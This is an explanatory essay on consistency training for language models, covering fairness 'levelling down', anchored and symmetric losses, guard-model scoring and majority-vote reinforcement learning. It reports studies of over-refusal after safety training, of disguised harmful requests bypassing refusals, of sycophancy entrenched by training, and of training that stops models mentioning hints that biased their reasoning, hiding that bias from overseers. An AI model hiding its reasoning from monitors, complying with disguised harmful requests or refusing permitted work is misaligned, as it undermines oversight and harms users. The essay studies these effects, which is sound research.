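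*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Its example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developers can flag more uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains after they have done this as much as they can, they can close it by flagging fewer White patients. More White patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits. The paper compares this to Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools after it was ordered to desegregate them.

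Levelling down can happen because a measure of equality doesn't specify how well the groups should be treated. Reward Expectation Matching has this weakness when used alone, because its penalty lowers the average reward on the higher-scoring prompt while raising it on the other. Demir and colleagues guard against this by adding the penalty to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which favors better answers to both prompts.

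An example shows how the two terms in the researchers' formula interact. Suppose answers to the male prompt average 8 points and answers to the female prompt average 6, each with a standard deviation of 2. The penalty has a weight of 0.1, the value the researchers chose. The figures are rounded.

| Answer | Quality term | Matching term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male prompt, one point above average | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
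| Male prompt, one point below average | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Female prompt, one point above average | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Female prompt, one point below average | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Training still favors the better answers to both prompts, but more strongly for the female prompt, so the answers to women can catch up without the answers to men getting worse. With the matching term alone, training would favor the worse answers to men. It would also do so with both terms if the gap exceeded about 5 points, because the matching term grows with the gap and the quality term doesn't. Doubling the matching term's weight would halve that threshold to 2.5 points. When the researchers doubled it for the transformed method, the gap in yes-or-no decisions shrank, but general quality and the judge scores fell.

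Their measure of general quality uses prompts that mention no people, so it would not reveal a decline in the answers to one group. To rule out levelling down, developers should report each group's average before and after training, not only the gap. Other ways of reducing bias can also lower quality. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that techniques aimed at bias about professions lowered a combined score for language ability and freedom from stereotypes on that topic by an average of 3.16 points.

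The quality term protects people only if it measures quality. The entropy reward has a term that favors high entropy, so a string of random letters would score well on that term.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal results. For a language model, this could mean rewarding a pair of answers only when both are good enough, like the reward described earlier. Prabhune and colleagues try to improve both answers by having a model write one for each gender and then merge them. The merged answer contained more information than either original in 78% of cases. This method takes more computation per question, and merging keeps a stereotype that appears in both answers.

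## Which answer should the other cases be trained to match?

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when a user asks plainly, and 35% of the time when the user presents it as fiction. PS-GRPO rewards an answer for resembling the answers to other wordings. If it compared answers by whether they refuse or comply, refusing the fictional version would match 95% of the answers to the plain one, so training would make refusals of the fictional version more likely. But complying with the plain request would match 65% of the answers to the fictional version, and refusing it only 35%, so training would also push the model to comply when the user asks plainly.

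This is symmetric agreement, in which training moves every answer toward the others. In anchored agreement, the developer picks one answer as the standard, and training moves only the rest. If the developer picks the answer to the plain request, its refusal rate stays at 95% and the fictional version's rate rises from 35% to match. If the developer picks the answer to the fictional version, the plain request's refusal rate falls from 95% to 35%.

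Most anchored methods use a loss on pairs of prompts, not a set-level reward. A loss is a penalty that training tries to lower. Once the developer has fixed the standard, the loss compares the model's response to each other prompt with that standard, one pair at a time. These methods are the main alternative to set-level rewards because they are meant to produce the same property with simpler tools, and the most basic version needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Researchers have also tried these methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, while the paraphrase experiments with set-level rewards used models of at most 32 billion parameters.

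### Meeting in the middle

A symmetric loss can make a model's answers to two prompts match without improving either answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* by Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) tests swarm distillation, an older method that trains a model to give the same answer probabilities under different formats of a question. The method trains the probabilities under each format to match those under the others, which pulls all of them toward their average.

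The researchers compared this with a target based on a majority vote. If the model gives the same answer in more than half of the formats, that answer becomes the target for all of them. Otherwise, training skips the question. Their full method also pulls the model's less confident predictions toward its most confident ones in the majority. The table shows average changes for Qwen 2.5 3B on 11 sets of classification questions, with 4 to 15 formats each. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

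| Training | Change in agreement rate, in points | Change in F1, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 |
| Majority answer as the target | +11.68 | +8.36 |
| Full method | +11.62 | +8.94 |

None of these methods used correct answers in training. The majority vote did well because the majority was often right, but it failed where the majority was unreliable. In one of the 11 sets, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The untrained model had an agreement rate of 85.0% on this task but an F1 of only 11.5. Training on the majority answer raised agreement to 87.2% and lowered F1 to 9.7.

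A model trained only on a symmetric loss can also collapse completely. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using only a symmetric KL divergence between paraphrases to train a model that answers questions about medical images. The model learned to give the same answer to every question, which makes the divergence zero. The researchers fixed this by adding an accuracy loss with equal weight.

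### A target from the whole set

Majority voting needs answers that a program can count. Guard models, which check whether a chatbot's reply is safe, give scores between 0 and 1 instead, so a developer has to decide how to combine the scores. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 (very safe) and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41 (unsafe).

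They had a small language model paraphrase each reply and then calculated one target score, p̂, for the whole set. Training lowers the average distance between the scores p₁, …, pₙ and the target:

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The median can be a better choice for p̂ than the mean, the more obvious option. Suppose a guard scores the safety of five paraphrases of an unsafe reply as 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. The mean is 0.52, just above the 0.5 threshold, so training toward it would teach the guard to call all five safe. The median is 0.3, which gives the correct verdict of unsafe.

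Pinneri and Louizos propose a third target that depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.25. If a few are much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, which leans slightly toward "unsafe".

They tested the three targets on a larger and a smaller model from each of three families. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on replies that the guard had scored between 0.25 and 0.75. It also shows the relative change in accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human safety labels. Each cell gives the average for the larger models, then for the smaller ones.

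| Target | Changed verdicts on uncertain replies | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 52.3%, 59.0% | |
| Mean | 13.8%, 3.2% | −0.7%, −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6%, 12.0% | −0.6%, −1.5% |
| Depends on the shape | 28.7%, 31.7% | +2.8%, +2.4% |

Training toward the mean produced the steadiest verdicts on these replies, partly because it pushed scores upward. For some models, no replies remained in the range the researchers call confidently unsafe. A guard that rated every reply safe would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. The third target produced somewhat less steady verdicts but was the only one to raise average accuracy, by about 1.8 percentage points for the larger models and 1.4 for the smaller ones.

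Even this target doesn't make an inaccurate guard model accurate. After training, the larger ShieldGemma model changed its verdict about half as often, but its accuracy in choosing between safe and unsafe rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%. The target still follows the main cluster of scores, so it is wrong if most of them are wrong. When a few paraphrases get much lower scores than the rest, the target moves toward "safe", even though the low scores may be correct.

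The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six models changed fewer verdicts on replies they had confidently called unsafe, but three changed more verdicts on replies they had confidently called safe.

Some of the paraphrases were also doubtful. One set treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent. After training, the larger Llama guard's score fell from 0.21 to 0.12 for the original and from 0.90 to 0.44 for the paraphrase, so the guard now flagged the paraphrase, which reads like ordinary security advice.

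### The plain prompt as the standard

A developer can pick the prompt on which the model is most likely to behave well and use its answer there as the target, instead of combining the answers. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the basic form of consistency training, uses the plain prompt. It fine-tunes the model to respond to an altered prompt with the answer it originally gave to the plain one. Chua and colleagues introduced BCT in 2024, and Irpan and colleagues extended it to harmful requests in October 2025.

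If y is the answer to the plain prompt, the loss is

−log π(y | altered prompt).

An answer with a probability of 0.01 under the altered prompt has a loss of about 4.6. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.7. Because y stays fixed, the model cannot lower the loss by changing its answer to the plain prompt, as it could with a symmetric loss.

Activation consistency training, or ACT, compares what happens inside the model before it starts to answer. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Write h(x) for the current model's activations on prompt x and h₀(x) for those of the model before training. The ACT loss is the average, over layers and positions in the text, of

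‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖².

This is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and it is zero when they are identical. The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share. If the altered prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", the shared ending is "What is 2 + 2?" Training on all positions made the model's behavior unstable.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggestion 49% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers copied in the activations from the plain prompt. Copying requires a plain version of each prompt, which a deployed model doesn't have, so ACT is meant to train the same effect into the model. ACT raised the rate to 64%, achieving less than half of the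 gain from copying.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The two methods did about equally well at avoiding suggested wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash already avoided them 86.0% of the time, and this rose to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Their results differed widely on disguised harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and on average across ClearHarm and a second test, WildguardTest. The last column shows the average share of requests answered on two tests of harmless requests that look harmful.

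| Version of the model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, two tests | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks, but the share of harmless requests that the model failed to answer rose from about 6% to about 25%. Every target in the training data was a refusal, so the model saw no examples of when to help. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce this over-refusal, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. They chose the training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some other settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less.

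The figures for harmless requests are less certain than those for attacks, partly because they come from only 191 prompts, compared with more than 3,000. A language model also judged the answers, and the researchers agreed with it on 91% of a difficult sample of harmful requests but only 79% of a difficult sample of harmless ones.

ACT's weak result on Gemini may not apply to other models. On Gemma 2 27B, ACT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, while BCT cut it to 3.5%. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT cut it from 76.4% to only 56.3%, while BCT cut it to 11.0%. Using both methods on Gemini did no better than BCT alone.

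The last row of the table tests whether the targets should be the model's own answers by taking them from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, instead. These targets gave weaker protection than BCT but led to less over-refusal. When the researchers trained Gemini to resist suggested answers using targets from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% when the targets were its own answers. A model's own answers also reflect its current rules, so a developer who changes the refusal policy can generate new targets instead of rewriting old ones.

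*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT with three ways of matching internal states on five kinds of failure. Matching the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next step, made the model better at resisting suggested answers than BCT did. But in a test where users repeatedly rejected a model's work and its replies became distressed, BCT nearly eliminated the distress, while all three internal methods made it worse. The researchers had edited the BCT targets in that test for tone, so they were not purely the model's own words.

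### Starting from a safe answer

Irpan and colleagues warn that BCT and ACT can make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to plain prompts are unsafe. To avoid this, they kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily each model refused. In a forum post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues explain that the harm in the plain request should be "nakedly obvious", which is why its answer is a reasonable standard.

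With this filter, training would correct Assistant B, as long as the plain wording is one of the nine that it refuses. The filter would remove the ten requests that Assistant A always answers. Someone also has to decide which answers the filter should treat as safe, which is easy when the right decision is always a refusal and harder for questions such as how long a criminal sentence should be.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested the warning on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models trained to agree with users, BCT raised the rate of confirming a user's mistake by an average of 10.0 points, and ACT raised it by 18.8. Only the ACT result was consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant. These models' plain answers were often sycophantic already, so those answers were a bad standard for training. Irpan and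 colleagues, by contrast, had started with models whose plain answers were mostly sound.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

BCT trains the model to reproduce a finished answer. But a deployed model continues from whatever it has already written, and a disguised request may lead it to begin in a way that never appears in the training text. On-policy consistency training, which Han and colleagues introduced in May 2026, trains the model on its own attempts instead.

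At each step, the current model samples an answer to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain prompt and calculates how probable it finds each piece of that same answer. For the piece yₜ, the difference is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | altered prompt, earlier pieces) − log π₀(yₜ | plain prompt, earlier pieces),

where π is the current model and π₀ is the frozen copy. Training tries to lower the average difference. Suppose the answer to a disguised request begins with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.5 under the altered prompt and 0.01 under the plain one. The difference is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, so training makes "Sure" less likely. If "Sorry" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the difference is about −2.1, and training makes it more likely.

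The sum of these differences, averaged over the model's own answers, is a KL divergence. The method therefore resembles the KL penalty in GRPO, except that the reference model sees the plain prompt. As a result, training moves the model's behavior on the altered prompt toward its earlier behavior on the plain one.

Han and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning on fixed answers, as in BCT. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning and 8.1% after on-policy training. After on-policy training, all three models gave matching answers with and without the suggestion more than 88% of the time.

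Both methods stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed collection of disguised requests. The researchers then tested them against attacks tailored to each trained model. On average, these attacks succeeded about 97% of the time against untrained models, 5% after BCT and close to 0% after on-policy training. On Qwen3-4B, the rates were 12% after BCT and 0% after on-policy training. The paper's abstract gives BCT an average defense rate of 87%, lower than the 95% implied by the results section. The 5% success rate is consistent with that section's results for individual models.

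On-policy training also did less damage than BCT to other abilities. After BCT on harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, had single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training preserved much more of its ability. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of on-policy training, because such a collapse is not typical of BCT. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 85.4% on MMLU after the same kind of training.

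The standard can also be the answer to a more informative prompt. To teach safety warnings, Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a prompt that stated the relevant fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The model in training saw only a parent's request for a snack recipe. In subjects the training had not covered, this method beat fine-tuning for two models and matched it for the third on SAGE-Eval, which tests whether models apply such facts. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because the trained model refused too much.

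On-policy training takes more compute than BCT because the model must keep generating new answers and the frozen copy must score them. It also depends on the frozen copy behaving well when given the better prompt. Han and colleagues compared it only with other consistency training methods, so their results don't show whether it beats a set-level reward.

### A set-level reward with an anchor

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, provide a more direct comparison between BCT and a set-level reward. Their method matches how often a model does something, such as choosing the option that a user hinted at. It samples many answers to each prompt x and calculates pₓ, the share that show the behavior. The target rate, p_ref, comes from one or more reference prompts. Each answer's reward is

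r = −(pₓ − p_ref) × (T − pₓ),

where T is 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for one answer depends on what the model does in its other answers, so this is a set-level reward. It can also be anchored or symmetric, depending on which prompts serve as the reference.

Suppose a model chooses a wrong option 40% of the time when the user hints at it and 5% of the time without the hint. The target is 5% if the reference is the prompt without the hint, and 22.5%, the average of the two rates, if the reference is both prompts.

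| Answer | Reward, plain prompt as reference | Reward, both prompts as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the hint, chooses the hinted option | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| With the hint, chooses another option | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Without the hint, chooses the same wrong option | none | +0.17 |
| Without the hint, chooses another option | none | −0.01 |

The symmetric version rewards the model for choosing a wrong option that nobody suggested, because this brings the two rates closer together. The researchers used the anchored version in their experiments. They think the symmetric version is useful when no prompt is clean enough to serve as the standard, as may happen with two customers' refund requests.

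They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of hint, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on that kind and five others. BCT reduced the influence of the kind used in training more than rate matching did. On the other five kinds, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching produced a significant average reduction with gpt-oss-20b.

The bigger difference was in the models' written reasoning. For questions where adding the hint had moved the model to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its response mentioned the hint. BCT made both models much less likely to mention the hint, including kinds of hint not used in training. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of those untrained kinds, although it did reduce gpt-oss-20b's mentions of the trained hint.

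BCT has this effect because its target answers come from prompts without a hint and so never mention one. Training penalizes the model for writing "the user suggested B" even when that honestly describes its reasoning. A developer checking the reasoning for bias would then see fewer signs of it in cases where the bias remains. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models that screened job candidates already gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, and such training could make that problem worse.

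Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect in preliminary tests. But rate matching took more computing, because it sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in all. The test questions were very hard, and the researchers sampled only one answer to each version, so some of the apparent switches toward a hinted option were random.

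On-policy consistency training may share BCT's weakness. The frozen copy's prompt doesn't include the hint, so the copy would assign low probability to any mention of one, and training would make the model less likely to mention it.

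## When does training for agreement make a model uniformly wrong?

In anchored training, the developer chooses the answer that the others have to match. When the reward is for agreement alone, no answer is chosen in advance, so the model's final answers depend on how it answered before training.

Suppose a model answers two paraphrases of a yes-or-no question correctly with chances p and q. The answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so the average agreement is

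pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in p is 2q − 1, which is negative whenever q is below one half. If the model usually gets the second paraphrase wrong, it can increase its reward by getting the first one wrong too. Likewise, the slope in q is 2p − 1.

If the chances of a correct answer are p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, agreement starts at 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and its slopes in p and q are both negative. Training therefore lowers both chances, which makes the slopes steeper, until p and q reach zero and agreement reaches 1. The reward nearly doubles, while the model goes from being right about a third of the time to never being right.

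If p and q start on opposite sides of one half, they first move toward each other. When training moves the two chances separately and without noise, the outcome depends on whether their average starts above or below one half. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when a user asks plainly and 35% of the time in a fictional frame. The average is 65%, so the model would end up refusing both. If it started at 60% and 35%, the average would be 47.5%, and it would end up helping with both, even though it used to refuse the plain request more often than not.

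Training for agreement is less likely to make a model uniformly wrong on questions with many possible wrong answers, as in the example about the capital of Morocco, but the derivation applies in full to a decision to refuse or comply.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

Now suppose each rollout can earn a points for agreement and c points for being correct. A right answer to the first paraphrase earns aq + c on average, and a wrong one earns a(1 − q). The right answer does better only if

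a(2q − 1) + c > 0.

The table shows how often the model must already get the other paraphrase right for this to hold.

| Weight of agreement compared with correctness | Other paraphrase must be right more than |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 0% of the time |
| 1.5 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 4 times | 37.5% |
| No reward for correctness | 50% |

Once the model always gets the other paraphrase wrong, q is zero and the condition becomes c > a. A lone right answer gains c points for being correct and loses a points for disagreeing. A settled wrong consensus therefore sustains itself whenever a exceeds c. (The earlier example with four rollouts put the limit at half the weight because it added up the agreement over two pairs instead of averaging it.)

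Con-RAG's training on short answers weighted the two rewards equally, as did the version of permutation-aware GRPO that Zheng and colleagues chose. Equal weights are exactly on the boundary, so grading errors can allow a wrong consensus to sustain itself. If the grader mislabels a share e of answers at random, the average gain from being correct shrinks from c to (1 − 2e)c. With 5% errors, the gain is 0.9c, and at equal weights a wrong consensus sustains itself once the model gets the other paraphrase right less than 5% of the time.

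Lowering the agreement weight may not correct a model that is uniformly wrong, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples. If the model gives the right answer one time in 1,000, about 2% of sets of 24 rollouts will include it. In the other sets, every rollout is wrong in the same way and earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

### Learning from a majority vote

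Most of the evidence on this danger comes from mathematics, where researchers use a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers one question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. All the answers come from one prompt, so the method doesn't train across paraphrases, but it similarly rewards the model for agreeing with itself, without using a reference answer.

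*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the theoretical result that, as training on this reward continues, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

When a model usually gives the wrong answer to a question, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by a small sample from errors caused by the model's tendency to give the wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, its bounds imply that a majority vote of 64 rollouts will be wrong at most 0.6% of the time if the model is right 70% of the time, and at least 99.4% of the time if the model is right 30% of the time.

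In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority-vote training helped at first, roughly doubling the model's average score on three held-out mathematics tests at its peak, but longer training could make performance collapse. The researchers recommend stopping early, at a point chosen with a small set of questions whose answers are known.

A model trained for agreement can collapse into giving the same wrong answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of this training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It earned the full reward both times because all its rollouts agreed.

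Other models still give different answers to different questions, but come to give the same answer every time they get the same question. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the competition problems in AMC23 and then sampled 32 answers to each.

| Version of the model | Right answers | Problems with at least one right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 12.42% | |
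| Trained on majority votes | 49.45% | 50.00% |
| Trained on the correct answers | 88.20% | 95.00% |

Majority voting quadrupled the share of right answers, which is the usual measure of success. But the two figures in its row are so close that the model must have solved half of the problems nearly every time and never solved the other half. Like Assistant A, it had become consistent on the problems it got wrong as well as those it got right.

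Such failures are easy to miss during training. Shen and colleagues also audited the rewards of a small Qwen model on a larger set of problems, and found that 94.67% of them were correct in the first 15 updates and 94.21% in the last 15. In the last 15, 82% of the mistakes were rewards for wrong answers. Overall accuracy can stay high even when the vote picks a wrong answer, because wrong answers that lose the vote correctly earn nothing. Suppose all 32 rollouts are wrong, five of them give the same answer, and the other 27 all give different ones. Those 27 receive the correct reward, an accuracy of 84%, but the only answer reinforced is the wrong one that the five rollouts shared.

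In another of their examples, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, ten are right and four give other wrong answers. GRPO's formula gives each of the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and each right answer −1.13. After enough updates like this, the right answer may stop appearing. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after the early period when only a minority of rollouts still give the right answer.

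### Luck in a close race

The most likely answer doesn't always win. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often sampling noise lets the runner-up overtake it. Let g be the natural logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's at the start, η the size of a training step, and σ the amount of noise that the votes add. If each answer's score moves separately and the steps are small, the runner-up wins with probability

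P(Z > g / (σ√η)),

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. In one of their simulations, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, making the steps a quarter as large would double the threshold and cut that chance to about 15%. Slower training therefore follows the model's initial preference more faithfully, which helps only if that preference is right.

In a real model the answers share parameters, so changing one answer also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues found that this can make an answer that started behind win. They accounted for this effect when they predicted, before any training, which answers would win in three models on multiple-choice questions. Their predictions were better than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

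A question counted as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer later became more probable on any of them.

Two training runs on the same model can therefore produce opposite fixed policies. If the model is almost evenly split on whether to answer a borderline medical question, a few samples early in training may determine whether it answers every user or none.

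### When wrong votes cancel out

These results make it surprising that majority-vote training works as often as it does. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by considering the whole batch of prompts used in each update. All the prompts change the same parameters, and at ordinary batch sizes a prompt's own rollouts account for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong label on one question therefore has little effect on the model's answer to that question. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction across the batch.

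Correct labels push the model in a shared direction because they all reward better reasoning, so their combined effect grows in proportion to their number. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred equally strong pushes add up to about ten times one push. The correct labels will therefore outweigh the wrong ones in a large enough batch.

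To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority votes and correct labels would produce from the same answers. After they corrected for the random choice of prompts, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for all five models.

They also flipped some of the correct labels, either at random or by a shared rule based on the length of the answer. The table shows how well the resulting update matched the one from correct labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means training would move the model away from right answers. Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.

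| Labels flipped | At random | By a shared rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority-vote training can correct a wrong majority. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 training steps on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

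Training on correct labels still worked better. On the full test, the share of problems where the majority answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes, and to 84.5% after training on correct labels. The errors from successive updates also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

This is compatible with the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues describe, because Wilson and colleagues followed a short run on a large and varied collection of problems, while test-time training repeats the same questions. Wilson and colleagues warn that this repetition could let the errors accumulate. They also expect majority votes to do worse where many people share a misconception, but they tested only mathematics.

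### Are errors of policy or prejudice unrelated?

Slips in different algebra problems are mostly unrelated. A prejudice is more like the shared rule in the table, because a model that marks applicants down for career breaks will do so in every application that contains one. Errors about refusals can also have a common cause. A model that answers harmful requests when they are framed as fiction may do so for weapons, drugs and fraud. In Larsen's tests, most of Llama's unstable prompts were about copyright.

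Large batches could even make a prejudice more prominent. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gave different decisions to otherwise identical Black and White applicants. Roughly 80% of those differences canceled out, and the rest favored Black applicants. If errors in training labels followed the same pattern, averaging over a large batch would remove most of the noise and keep the bias.

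The harm depends on how strong the bias is. In the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, a reward model that favored certain kinds of answers on every prompt still scored 0.982, where 1 is ideal. A weak shared preference changes the direction of each update only slightly, but a larger batch won't remove this effect.

The choice of equivalence set also matters. Rewarding agreement between applications that are identical except for the name, Mary or Mark, can close the gap the names cause, but it doesn't correct a penalty for a career break that appears in both.

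*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the closest evidence on errors of policy. Its experiments mixed harmful requests into the questions used for majority-vote training. Training strengthened refusals when the model already refused most of these requests, and strengthened compliance when it already complied with most of them. The effect on refusals was larger because harmful answers varied more, which made their majorities weaker. A reward that sorted answers only into "refused" and "complied" would remove this protection, since different harmful answers would count as agreeing.

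In mathematics, a developer can check a majority answer against outside evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turned the calculations in each rollout into a program, ran it, and gave extra votes to the rollouts whose answers it confirmed. The method helped most on harder tests, where wrong majorities were more common. It raised a small model's score from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on an easier test.

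No program can check whether a refund was fair or a refusal was justified, so a developer would need human labels for at least some cases. Shen and colleagues got more use out of a limited number of labels by training a second model on labelled problems, concentrating on majority answers that were wrong and minority answers that were right. They then used this model to correct the votes on new problems. With Llama on one set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the rewards from 75.66% to 96.12%. But if the second model had learned the same bias as the model in training, it would approve that model's mistakes. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

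### Why consistency does not single out truth

Researchers had already met this problem when they tried to find out what a model knows from its internal activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the statement and p⁻ the probability for its negation, the main part of the loss is

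[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A second part rules out the easy solution of giving both a probability of 0.5. The method needs no labels. Its inventors hoped it would find truth because few other features in a model were likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. For example, a pattern that records whether the user would agree with a statement could give 1 to "The earth is flat" and 0 to "The earth is not flat" if the user believes the earth is flat. The loss is then [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0, the same as for a pattern that records the truth. In their experiments, methods of this kind picked out the most prominent feature, which was not always knowledge.

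Contrast-consistent search reads a model without changing it, whereas an agreement reward changes how the model behaves, but in both cases consistent answers can still be wrong. A good refusal policy gives the same decision for every paraphrase of a request, and so does a policy of refusing everything about chemistry. The developer cannot tell from agreement across paraphrases which of the two the model has learned.

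### Is a consistent error better than an inconsistent one?

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* argues that when its training produces consistent but wrong answers, they are still better than inconsistent wrong answers, which are unpredictable and contradict one another.

A rise in average accuracy can hide a growing number of consistent errors. Con-RAG's training roughly doubled Llama's accuracy on MuSiQue. Both answers in a pair can't be right more often than the answers are right on average, so the results imply that at least 36% of pairs were consistent without being right before training, and at least 47% afterwards. These figures are rough, because the researchers measured accuracy on the original questions and consistency on the paraphrases, but they suggest that consistent right answers and consistent errors both became more common.

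Statistics offers some support for preferring consistent errors. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain that

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose a job should pay $60,000, and a model's estimates average $58,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. In thousands of dollars, the average squared error is 2² + 3² = 13. If the model gave $58,000 every time, the error would be only 4, even though every estimate would still be too low.

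This works because the average stays the same. The average can't stay the same with a yes-or-no decision, since a model that is right 40% of the time can only become consistent by being always right or always wrong. In the table, a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer counts as 0, and the error is measured from 1.

| Model | Bias² | Noise² | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right 40% of the time | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
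| Never right | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
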